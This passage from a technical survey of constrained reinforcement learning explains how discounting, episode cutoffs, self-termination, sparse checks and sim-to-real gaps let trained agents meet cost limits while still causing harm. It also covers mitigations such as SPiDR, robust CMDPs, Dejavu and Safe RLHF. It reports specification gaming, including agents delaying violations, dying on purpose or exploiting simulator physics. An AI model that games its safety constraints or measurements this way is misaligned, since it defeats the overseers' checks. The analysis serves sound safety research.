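for a long episode. Roy and colleagues use this factor to convert between the two. At a discount factor of 0.99, a rate of 0.1 becomes a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

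This conversion fails for policies that don't spread their violations evenly. Suppose the delivery robot's episodes last 1,000 steps, so the designers intend to allow 100 violations. A policy that behaves for 230 steps and violates at every later step has a discounted cost of

$$\frac{0.99^{230}}{1-0.99} \approx 9.9,$$

which is under the limit, although it commits 770 violations. A policy that violates on its first 11 steps and never again has a discounted cost of 10.5 and fails.

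Training can favor delaying a violation when the cost has a lower discount factor than the reward. With 0.999 for reward and 0.99 for cost, a violation at step 230 keeps 79% of its reward but only 10% of its cost. If the discount factors are equal, a 230-step delay shrinks the reward and the cost by the same proportion, so the policy gains nothing by waiting.

The problem also appears when an action brings reward now and harm later. Suppose a shortcut gains the robot one parcel immediately but puts it in a crowd 230 steps later, where it has five near misses. With a multiplier of 1, the discounted penalty is only 0.5, so training favors the shortcut.

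Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that discounting can make an infinite total cost look better than a finite one. In their example, a robot starts at position 0 on a line, its goal is at position 5, and each step from position n costs n + 1. Walking to the goal costs a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at position 0 costs 1 per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, walking costs 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the best policy never reaches the goal. At 0.95, walking costs 13.1 and staying costs 20, so the robot walks. They study cost minimization, but the same arithmetic applies to a cost limit. At a discount factor of 0.9, a limit of 11 would allow the robot to stay at position 0 forever but not to walk to the goal.

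### Tests of discounted and undiscounted limits

*ACPO* (2023) argues that discounted costs lead algorithms to policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. This follows from the discounting formula, but trained agents that behave this way are harder to find. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which presents the same algorithm, adds that methods designed for discounted constraints often do poorly when the constraint is on average cost. This poor performance could have several causes besides delayed violations.

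An older comparison has the same weakness. In *SaFormer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained policies on fixed datasets from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The cost was the total torque on the robot's joints, a proxy for motor wear. They point out that torque in the last step wears out a motor as much as torque in the first, so the undiscounted limit is more realistic. BCQ-L adds a Lagrange multiplier to a standard method for learning from fixed data, and CPQ stops the policy from learning from actions that its cost critic estimates to be unsafe.

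| Dataset | Discount factor | Limit | SaFormer | BCQ-L | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.99 | 400 | 399 | 422 | 401 |
| Medium | 1 | 4,490 | 4,487 | 4,530 | 4,548 |
| Medium-replay | 0.99 | 400 | 397 | 418 | 410 |
| Medium-replay | 1 | 4,300 | 4,290 | 4,444 | 4,408 |
| Medium-expert | 0.99 | 400 | 395 | 425 | 394 |
| Medium-expert | 1 | 4,300 | 4,297 | 4,469 | 4,370 |

Both baselines exceeded every undiscounted limit, by 1% to 4%, but BCQ-L also exceeded every discounted limit, by 4% to 6%. The undiscounted limits were looser. Over 1,000 steps they allow 4.3 to 4.5 units of torque per step, while a discounted limit of 400 allows 4.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the undiscounted violations to the instability of Q-learning without discounting. Both baselines use Q-learning to train their critics. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each version of the cost,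 so no policy was trained under a discounted limit and then tested against an undiscounted one. The comparison therefore shows that undiscounted costs are hard to learn, but it does not test whether policies delay their violations.

A newer experiment comes closer to testing this. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl and a drone to avoid obstacles. They wanted the probability of any violation during an episode to stay below some $\delta$. Their cost adds up unsafe steps and allows an average of $\delta/N$ per step in an episode of $N$ steps. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of having any. With discounting, late violations weigh less, and the guarantee weakens to $\delta\kappa$, where

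$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

The humanoid's episodes last 10 seconds at 50 actions per second, or 500 steps. For $\delta$ = 5%, a discount factor of 0.999 gives $\kappa = 1.3$ and a guaranteed limit of 6.5%. A factor of 0.99 gives $\kappa = 30$ and a limit of 150%, which guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowance per step by $\kappa$ restores the 5% limit, but at a discount factor of 0.99 this makes the constraint 30 times stricter.

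Mestres and colleagues kept the discount anyway because it worked better in practice. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which counts late and early violations equally. Their method had far fewer such episodes than ordinary PPO, and they describe their guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed. This is some evidence that policies trained on a discounted cost don't delay violations, though it is limited because a squatting robot gains little by waiting a few seconds before breaking a height limit.

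### Why practical algorithms are less exposed

Two common shortcuts probably help discourage late violations. Roy and colleagues convert the limit with the discounted formula but then compare it with the plain average cost over a batch of steps. The robot that misbehaves after step 230 would have an average cost of 0.77 against a limit of 0.1, so its multiplier would rise. Many algorithms also weight every step of an episode equally when they update the policy, although the discounted objective calls for less weight on later steps. Mestres and colleagues list this among the standard practices that bias their estimates. The bias is useful here because the update then discourages a violation at step 230 as strongly as one at the start.

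Neither shortcut fully corrects the critic. Roy and colleagues still train their cost critics with a discount factor below 1 for numerical stability, which makes the predicted cost of an action small when the harm comes much later. In *Recovery RL* (2020), episodes end at the first violation, so without discounting, the critic's output equals the probability of a future violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain violation 230 steps away has a predicted cost of 0.099, which is within a 10% risk limit. The prediction rises as the violation gets closer, and the agent can still turn back if it isn't too late.

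The most direct alternative is to limit the average cost per step. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) shows that CPO-type algorithms need only minor changes to do this and still have a bound on the worst violation. But no finite amount of harm affects a long-run average, so a robot that has 1,000 near misses in its first week and none afterward has a long-run average cost of zero.

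Benchmarks can obscure these differences. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) defines cost as an infinite discounted sum, but researchers usually compare its standard limit of 25 with the total cost of an episode. A formal guarantee about the discounted sum doesn't necessarily apply to the episode cost they report.

### Costs after the cutoff

A simulator can't run forever, so training cuts episodes off after some number of steps $H$. If each step costs at most $c_{\max}$, the discounted cost that remains uncounted is at most

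$$\frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1, this bound is 36.6 for $H = 100$ and 0.004 for $H = 1{,}000$. At 100 steps, the uncounted cost can be more than three times the robot's limit of 10. It is negligible at 1,000 steps only because discounting gives almost no weight to costs that far away. The undiscounted cost after the cutoff has no upper bound.

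A policy could exploit the cutoff by causing harm that occurs after it. Near the end of an episode, the robot might save time by dropping parcels in a doorway, where people trip over them after the count has stopped. Algorithms can reduce this problem by treating the cutoff as an interruption and keeping the critic's prediction for the last state in the learning target, instead of replacing it with zero. This works only if the critic has learned to predict the harm from blocked doorways, which requires some episodes in which doorways are blocked early enough for people to trip before the cutoff.

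### Ending an episode early

A policy that can end its own episode can stop costs from accumulating. Suppose a delivery robot has one near miss an hour and a limit of two per shift. Over an eight-hour shift it has eight near misses, four times the limit. If it drives into a ditch after two hours and the simulator resets, it has only two and meets the limit.

The Lagrange multiplier can give the agent a reason to end the episode early. Each hour of work adds $5 - \lambda$ to the combined score. Once the multiplier passes 5, every further hour lowers the score, and the best policy is to head straight for the ditch. Roy and colleagues warn that penalties can lead agents to try to end an episode and that bonuses can lead them to prolong it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar result for an idealized agent, which seeks its own termination if its rewards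 are negative and avoids it if they are positive. During constrained training, the sign of the combined reward can change as the multiplier rises.

Trained agents respond to episode and level boundaries, but the known cases involve rewards and penalties rather than cost limits. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent died on purpose to repeat a high-reward level. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game that Turner and colleagues later used, reports the opposite effect. When the penalty was based on the starting state, agents in levels with random growth received large penalties early in each episode, which discouraged them from starting new ones.

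Limiting the rate of violations per step instead of the total removes part of the incentive to end episodes early, since a shorter episode has fewer steps to divide by. But it creates an incentive to pad episodes with safe steps. A robot with 10 violations in 100 steps has a rate of 10%, and if it then waits in an empty yard for 900 steps, its rate falls to 1%.

Designers can also assign a cost to termination. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step left in the shift when it stops, stopping never results in a lower total cost than continuing. A robot that finishes its work early would also incur this cost, so the designers would need a reliable way to recognize when the work is actually finished.

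The cleaning robot in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* shows how discounting can weaken a penalty applied at the end of an episode. The robot received a reward of 1 for picking up dirt, whether or not it delivered the dirt to a bin. During training, it received a penalty of 2 if it was still carrying dirt on the last of 40 steps, to discourage it from keeping the dirt. After training, the robot delivered two units and was still holding a third when the test ended.

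The paper attributes the shortfall to a robot that had not yet learned efficient routes. The final penalty may also have contributed. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away has a discounted value of 0.98, less than the immediate reward of 1. At 30 steps away, it is 0.43. The network's input also contained no clock, so the robot couldn't tell how soon the penalty would apply. A single test run can't settle which explanation is right, but a final penalty has to be large enough to outweigh immediate rewards after discounting, and the agent has to be able to tell when it will apply.

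*CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, penalizes violations through termination. Each violation cuts off all future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation, although the simulated robot keeps moving. If the expected future reward is 20, a violation with a 10% termination probability reduces it by 2. Terminating after every violation would be stricter, but according to the paper, it can impair exploration and would prevent the robot from learning to recover from violations. The method also depends on future reward being positive. If the expected future reward were -20, the same violation would increase it by 2.

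### Violations between checks

Software usually checks for a cost once per action. Suppose the delivery robot's counter checks once per second for people within half a meter, and the robot passes a standing person at a distance of 45 centimeters. The robot is within half a meter of the person for 44 centimeters of its path. At 0.5 meters per second, that takes 0.87 seconds, so the counter has an 87% chance of registering the near miss. At 1.5 meters per second, the chance is 29%. The robot can therefore cut its measured cost by two thirds by driving past people three times as fast, which is more dangerous but also lets it deliver more parcels.

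There seem to be no published cases of a trained agent that learned to exploit the time between checks, so this loophole is so far only derived. Control theorists have studied the underlying problem for safety filters, however. The barrier condition in the section on filters keeps $h$ at or above zero at each check but doesn't restrict it in between. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that meeting the continuous-time version of the condition only at the checks isn't enough for safety either. It adds a margin that bounds how much the condition can change between them. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead adds a buffer $\delta$ to the step-by-step condition. In the notation used earlier, this gives

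$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t) + \delta,$$

and the paper proves that the system is safe at all times if the buffer is large enough.

Suppose the delivery robot's $h$ (its distance to the nearest person minus half a meter) changes by at most 2 meters per second and the filter acts ten times per second. Between two checks, the distance can shrink by up to 10 centimeters and recover. The robot is therefore safe throughout if $h$ is at least 0.1 at every check. With $\eta = 0.1$, a buffer of 0.01 is enough to keep $h$ at or above that level. At 100 checks per second, the distance could shrink by only 1 centimeter between checks.

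*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that, without a buffer, the system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set if the error from holding each action between checks is small enough. Faster checks shrink this error. All these results require a limit on how fast things can change. For example, if the distance between a cyclist and the robot can change at up to 7.5 meters per second, it can shrink by 37 centimeters and recover between two checks a tenth of a second apart.

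Shortening the time step to check costs more often also makes later costs count for less, unless designers raise the discount factor. At ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a cost ten seconds away keeps 37% of its weight. At 100 steps per second it keeps 0.004%, and raising the discount factor to 0.999 restores it to about 37%. Designers can also avoid the problem by checking costs more often than the policy acts. In Mestres and colleagues' humanoid training, for example, the simulator runs at 200 steps per second and the policy at 50. The cost of each action could be the worst value across its four simulated steps.

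### Budgets carried in the state

An algorithm can keep an undiscounted running total of the cost and show it to the agent. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does this by adding a variable to the state that starts at minus the limit and rises by the cost of each step. With a limit of two near misses, the variable starts at −2, and the third near miss brings it to 1. Any value above zero exceeds the limit, no matter when the near misses happened. The robot that commits no violations for 230 steps would reach a limit of 100 violations at step 330, and each of its remaining 670 violations would count as exceeding it.

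Such a budget is hard to learn from. The paper notes that if the agent must never exceed the budget, all violations are equally bad, so an agent already over it may receive little signal about how to improve. Mestres and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to constrain the probability of a violation directly. Learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse, and they returned to a cost per step.

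An agent can also exceed its budget even when it is shown how much remains. SaFormer gives its network the remaining budget at each step, proposes many actions, and uses a separate critic to discard those whose predicted future cost is too high. On the HalfCheetah datasets, it met 11 of 12 undiscounted limits. When Zhang and colleagues removed the critic, SaFormer exceeded more than half of the limits they tested. On one dataset with a limit of 4,215, for example, removing the critic raised the cost from 4,204 to 4,305.

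A budget can also affect when an agent takes risks. A robot that reaches the last hour of its shift with both allowed near misses unused has a reason to hurry, because the allowance will expire. If every episode starts with a new budget, the agent again has a reason to end episodes early. Splitting one long shift into ten short ones would raise the allowance from 2 near misses to 20. Keeping a daily count that carries over across resets would prevent this.

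### Limits that apply from every state

A limit on expected cost averages over starting states as well as over time, so a policy can meet the limit and still be dangerous from some starting states if it is safe enough from others. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) applies the limit to each starting state separately, with a network that outputs a multiplier for each. For some states, no policy can meet the limit. A car that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, so it can't avoid an obstacle 30 meters ahead. The multiplier for such a state keeps rising, which helps engineers identify it.

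The limit in Ma and colleagues' method is still discounted and covers only starting states, so the policy that waits 230 steps would still pass. That policy would fail if the limit applied from every state the robot visits, because its discounted cost from step 230 onward is close to 100. In general, if the discounted cost from every visited state is at most 10, the long-run violation rate can't exceed 0.1, because a policy's discounted future cost, averaged over the states it visits in the long run, equals its violation rate divided by $1-\gamma$.

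A cost limit of zero stops an agent from gaining by delaying violations, without any change to the discount. Wagner and colleagues point out that when costs can't be negative, a discounted total of zero means that no violation happens at any step. This holds for the true cost, but a critic that estimates the cost can miss late violations. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 1,000 adds only 0.00004 to the total, far too little for the critic to distinguish from zero.

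*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) requires every state at every step to be safe, instead of constraining a sum of costs. Like the stricter filter that Oh and colleagues tested, its filter relies on a backup policy and an exact model of how the system moves. It kept the system safe in every trial in tests on lane keeping and on a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. The proof covers the moments when the controller acts, and Yun and colleagues note that safety between those moments also requires smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate.

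Constraints on single steps can also conflict with a limit on the total. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each violation as a risk that the agent's future reward ends, and tests this on eight tasks with the usual limit of 25 per episode. The method led to substantially fewer violations than an unconstrained agent, but a single setting for the risk per step didn't always correspond to the limit of 25. Designers who have a total budget, such as a maximum for motor wear, therefore still need to count the total.

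## Constraints that hold in training and fail after deployment

Even accurate cost measurements from training apply only to the training environment. Robots usually learn in a simulator, where practice is fast and crashes hurt nobody, and then run on hardware whose motors, tires and surroundings behave differently. This sim-to-real gap, a form of distribution shift, can cause a policy to exceed a cost limit that it met in simulation.

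### Passive mismatch and exploited simulators

If real sidewalks are busier than simulated ones, and this raises every policy's near misses by 30%, a delivery robot trained to a limit of 2 near misses per shift will have 2.6 after deployment. This is passive mismatch, because training didn't steer the robot toward the error. A lower training limit would correct for it.

Suppose that simulated pedestrians always jump aside when the robot drives at them. The robot can learn in training that driving straight at a crowd is the fastest way through and causes no near misses. Real people are slower to move, so the same behavior can cause near misses after deployment. This is exploitation as defined earlier, because a robot that copies human-operated carts would hardly be affected by the difference.

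An experiment on a KUKA industrial arm seems to show the passive kind of failure, as the miscalibrated filter margins mostly did. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to move the arm to four targets, with a cost if a joint reached its safety limit. The policy met its cost limit in simulation, but on the real arm it reached the joint limits for some of the targets. The researchers then continued training on the real arm. When they optimized only the reward, the arm sped up, overshot its targets and triggered the safety limits more. When they also optimized the cost, the arm approached more slowly or stayed away from a target near a joint limit, and its average cost fell. Such training requires hardware that can withstand the violations that occur during it.

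In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy in a simulator can be unrealizable, meaning that it relies on a combination of state and action that no policy can reach in the real world. Their proof uses an environment with five states, where the shortest simulated path to the goal passes through a state that the real robot can't get out of. The best simulated policy exploits this shortcut and fails completely on deployment, while a policy that takes a longer route succeeds in both versions. A better optimizer can make the outcome worse here, because a weak one might never find the shortcut.

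The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but Yu and colleagues also saw it on hardware. They used a simulator to improve policies for a multi-fingered robot hand. When training could change the policy without limit, one policy learned to push a ball by striking the table hard and trapping the ball, which worked only with the simulator's contact physics. Another, screwing in a light bulb, twisted so hard that it pulled the fixture's stand off the table. These policies maximized a reward and had no cost limit. A limit on contact force might not have helped much, because the simulator would have computed that force using the same faulty physics.

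Their remedy limits training to actions that a policy learned from real demonstrations could already produce, apart from small corrections. Across eight tasks, this raised average success on the real robot from 37.8% to 89.9%. The supporting theory assumes that the simulator ranks realizable policies correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a reward but not for a cost limit, because the limit is an absolute number.

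### Domain randomization and the average cost

The most common safeguard against the sim-to-real gap is domain randomization, which trains one policy in many versions of the simulator with different physics. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, simulated racing drones varied by up to 10% in thrust and 5% in mass, with control delays of up to 40 milliseconds. The resulting policies flew real drones with no further training.

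However, randomization can't replace a reasonable model. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, researchers working on a four-legged robot in 2018 found that varying the physics wasn't enough. They first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomized what remained uncertain. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that very wide randomization ranges can include scenarios no policy can solve, which makes training less stable and the policy worse.

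For a constrained agent there is a further problem. The usual approach limits the average cost over the simulated environments:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i(\pi) \le d,$$

where $C_i(\pi)$ is the policy's cost in environment $i$. But the robot will work in one real environment, and its cost there may be far from the average. Suppose the designers train the delivery robot on three kinds of pavement, with a limit of 2 near misses per shift:

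| Pavement | Near misses, fast policy | Near misses, careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Wet | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Icy | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The fast policy delivers more parcels and meets the limit exactly during training, so training selects it. In an icy city, it has 4.5 near misses per shift. The careful policy would stay within the limit everywhere, but the constraint doesn't make training more likely to select it.

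Adding environments can even loosen the constraint. If the designers add a fourth in which the robot never has a near miss, the fast policy's average falls to 1.5. Near misses on ice could then rise to 6.5 before the average returned to 2.

Something like this may have happened with the KUKA arm. Josifovski and colleagues varied the stiffness and damping of its joints between 10 and 1,000 in simulation. They later matched the real arm with a stiffness of 10 and a damping of 20, at the low end of that range. If training sampled the range evenly, only about 1% of the simulated arms had damping as low as the real one's, and their violations would hardly have affected the average.

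A randomized constraint can also fail for reasons other than averaging. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives an example in which the limit fails however close every simulator is to reality. The agent chooses once between a riskier and a safer action. Either action can lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step forever, or to a state that brings neither. The probability of reaching the costly state is 0.55 for the riskier action and 0.50 for the safer one in every simulator, but 0.60 and 0.55 in reality. The cost limit corresponds to a probability of 0.55, so the riskier action is exactly at the limit in simulation and over it in reality. At a discount factor of 0.99, its expected real cost is 59.4 against a limit of 54.5.

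The error is 0.05 for both actions, so this is passive mismatch. The limit would fail even if the error were arbitrarily small, because the best simulated policy leaves no margin for error. Giving some simulators more weight wouldn't help, since they are identical in this example.

Widening the ranges didn't solve the problem in a more realistic test by the same researchers. They trained a simulated race car with throttle settings between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The car exceeded its cost limit in the test environment every time. The training simulator left out the forces between tires and ground that the test environment included, so no throttle setting could make the car skid during training.

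### SPiDR's penalty for disagreement

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, keeps domain randomization but makes the cost more pessimistic where the simulators disagree. It starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \;+\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the average cost over the simulators $\xi$. In the second term, $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulator's next state and the real one, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. The constant $L$ is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state.

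Small simulator errors can add up to a large gap between simulated and real cost. Suppose the simulator misplaces the delivery robot by 1 centimeter per step, and moving the robot by a meter changes its expected future near misses by at most 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is 99 × 0.01, or about 1. To guarantee a real cost of at most 2, the designers would have to hold the simulated cost to about 1.

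Nobody can compute $D_\xi$ without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses a substitute. At each step, it gives the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different physics and compares their predictions. It then trains on the cost

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predicted next states, summed over the components of the state, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of this penalty (it isn't the Lagrange multiplier).

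Suppose the delivery robot brakes hard, and simulators with dry, wet and icy pavement predict that it will slow to 1.0, 1.1 and 1.35 meters per second. The variance is about 0.022. With $\lambda = 40$, this adds a penalty of about 0.9 to the step, nearly as much as a near miss. If the robot is rolling slowly, the three predictions are nearly the same and the penalty is close to zero. Training therefore favors policies that seldom need to brake hard.

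The researchers trained all policies in simulation, then tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and hard collisions incurred a higher cost than gentle ones. The Go1 had to follow speed commands, and it incurred a cost of 1 at every step when any joint exceeded 75% of its limit.

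Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it on both. SPiDR's policies also earned more reward on the car, because the ordinary policies drove fast and overshot the goal. Performance on the Go1 was about the same. The Go1 result held when the researchers switched from SAC to PPO, so it doesn't seem to depend on one training algorithm.

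The researchers also tightened the limit on the race car, which lowered the real cost but never enough. Even a limit of zero in simulation didn't help, because the algorithm failed to satisfy it, as in the earlier experiments with tightened limits.

The comparison with RAMU, an earlier method that trains against pessimistic estimates of the dynamics, is less informative. On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed their commands in 12% of trials (± 4.8 points) and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's never fell. But RAMU learned in a single simulator without randomization, using its default settings. As and colleagues consider the missing randomization the main reason for the falls, and they didn't test RAMU with randomization. On a set of standard simulated tasks, RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well.

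SPiDR's guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the true mismatch everywhere, and proving that takes several assumptions. Expected future cost must change smoothly with the state, the set of states must be bounded, and the simulators' predictions must always show some spread. Most importantly, the real dynamics must be close to the average of the simulated ones, as measured by KL divergence. That divergence is infinite if the real world can produce an outcome that no simulator can. SPiDR's simulators can all be wrong in the same way, just as an ensemble of cost critics can. If they all model perfect grip, their predictions may agree closely on a turn where the real car would skid.

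Even so, SPiDR was the only method that met the limit in the simulated race with missing tire forces. This is probably because simulators' predictions still differ most for fast, sharp maneuvers when tire forces are left out, and those are also the maneuvers in which a real car skids. Many machines could plausibly have a similar overlap, but their designers can't assume it.

The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, also has to be chosen. The researchers suggest starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it on the real system until the cost is close to the limit. The first deployment is safe if the initial value is large enough, but later ones face the selection effect described earlier. With only five or ten trials per setting, the smallest $\lambda$ that passes may have passed partly by luck.

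### Robust CMDPs

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case. The designers specify a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics, called the uncertainty set, and solve

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_R^P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_C^P(\pi) \le d.$$

If the set consists of the three pavements, the fast policy fails because it has 4.5 near misses on ice, and the careful policy passes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes the set as all dynamics plausible given the available data. *Fuz-RL* (2026) instead includes all dynamics within a chosen distance of one nominal model.

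This guarantee holds for each model in the set, so good results on dry pavement can't make up for bad ones on ice. It doesn't cover conditions outside the set, such as a steep icy hill that nobody thought to include. A larger set covers more possibilities but leaves fewer policies that satisfy the constraint, and perhaps none.

Robust CMDPs are also hard to solve. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) points out that the worst model depends on the policy, so it can change with every update. The model that is worst for reward can also differ from the one that is worst for cost. To make the problem tractable, many methods let the worst case vary independently across states and actions. The robot then has to prepare for pavement that is icy only where it needs to brake, which can make it more cautious than any real street requires.

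### Testing a candidate on the incumbent's data

The guarantees of SPiDR and robust CMDPs depend on how well the designers' models cover reality. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids this dependence with a method called Dejavu, which assumes that a safe policy, the incumbent, is already running in the real environment. A new candidate policy learns in simulation and must pass a test on data the incumbent has collected before it can act in the real environment and replace the incumbent.

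The test relies on importance weighting, which estimates how one policy would do from the records of another. Suppose the incumbent robot waits at 80% of crowded crossings and drives on at 20%, while the candidate would do each half the time. In 100 recorded crossings, the incumbent waited 80 times, with 4 near misses, and drove on 20 times, with 8. The candidate drives on 2.5 times as often (0.5/0.2), so each of those 8 near misses counts as 2.5. It waits 0.625 times as often (0.5/0.8), so each of the other 4 counts as 0.625. The estimate for the candidate is

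$$8 \times 2.5 + 4 \times 0.625 = 22.5$$

near misses per 100 crossings, compared with the incumbent's 12. If the limit is 20, the candidate should fail. The simulator plays no part in this calculation, so its errors can't bias the result.

The method can't evaluate actions that the incumbent never takes, because it has no records of them to reweight. It also becomes unstable over long episodes, because the weights of successive steps multiply. If the incumbent happened to drive on at ten crossings in a row, that episode would have a weight of $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500, and could dominate the estimate.

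Dejavu therefore caps each cumulative weight. The proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap. If some do, the estimate can only come out too low, because costs are never negative and a cap can only reduce a weight. With a cap of 2 in the example, the estimate becomes 8 × 2 + 4 × 0.625 = 18.5, which is under the limit, so the candidate passes when it should fail. The cap biases the test toward passing by underweighting the behavior that the candidate would make much more common.

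Tangri and Calliess provide a way to detect this by checking the average weight, which is exactly 1 without a cap. In the example, the capped weights average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.9, so the cap has removed a tenth of the total. Since each crossing here has at most one near miss, the estimate can be too low by at most 10 near misses per 100 crossings (the actual error is 4). This check can show that the assumption has failed, but the pass rule doesn't correct for it.

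Some other algorithms cap each step's weight before multiplying. Tangri and Calliess prove that this would be much worse for a safety test. With a cap of 1 per step, the candidate's estimated cost can't be higher on average than the incumbent's cost. So if the incumbent is comfortably within the limit, any candidate would pass given enough data, however dangerous.

A candidate passes if the upper confidence bound on its cost, plus an allowance for uncounted cost beyond the end of each recording, is within the limit. The bound is based on a running score that behaves like a gambler's capital. The score starts at 1, grows after episodes with low weighted cost and shrinks after episodes with high weighted cost. If the candidate's true cost is over the limit, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Engineers can therefore check the result after every batch of data and stop as soon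 as the candidate passes, without raising the risk of a false pass.

The risk of error would still grow with repeated tests, so Dejavu divides a fixed total error probability among them. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the total. In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first incumbent was unsafe, so the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%.

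Tangri and Calliess tried this on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs per task and a second, deliberately optimistic simulator for training. Dejavu stayed within its 10% allowance on all three. An older method with a similar test was also safe but hardly improved on its first policy. CPO, trained directly in the deployment environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. SPiDR was also safe but earned less than Dejavu. It used no deployment data for training, and its penalty had to be tuned to each environment. Twenty runs are too few to check a 10% allowance closely, and nobody seems to have tested Dejavu on a physical robot yet.

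The main practical difficulty is the amount of data the test needs. When random variation between episodes dominates, halving the distance between a candidate's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the number of episodes required. The most rewarding policies tend to be close to the limit, so they are the hardest to approve. A candidate that differs greatly from the incumbent also needs more data, because its weights vary more. Dejavu's training step therefore penalizes departures from the incumbent, so large improvements have to come in several stages.

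The guarantee also assumes that the real environment doesn't change. If the current delivery robot collected its records in summer, the test could approve a candidate that is safe on dry pavement but exceeds the limit on ice.

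## Learned harmfulness costs in language model training

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training raises the scores that this model gives the chatbot's responses. Nobody can write a formula for harmful text, so a constrained version of RLHF needs a learned cost as well. Each response gets a single score once it is complete, so discounting and episode limits matter much less than they do for robots. Most of the difficulty comes from how training averages the scores and from errors in the scores.

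### The Safe RLHF objective

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced the standard method, in which crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harm separately. They label a response safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They also rank pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. When workers gave a single overall preference instead, they agreed with each other less often (61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety).

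A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. For a pair of responses with costs $C_w$ and $C_l$, where people ranked the first as more harmful, its training loss is

$$-\log\sigma(C_w - C_l)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_w C_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_l C_l).$$

Here $s$ is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

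The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs, while the other two depend on their signs. If the detailed answer has a cost of 2 and the refusal −3, the loss is 0.18. If both costs were 4 higher, at 6 and 1, the ranking would still be right and the first term wouldn't change. But the refusal's cost would be on the wrong side of zero, so the loss would rise to 1.32. Training on the labels therefore makes zero the border between safe and unsafe.

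Dai and colleagues wanted the language model to be as helpful as possible while every response stayed on the safe side of that border:

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

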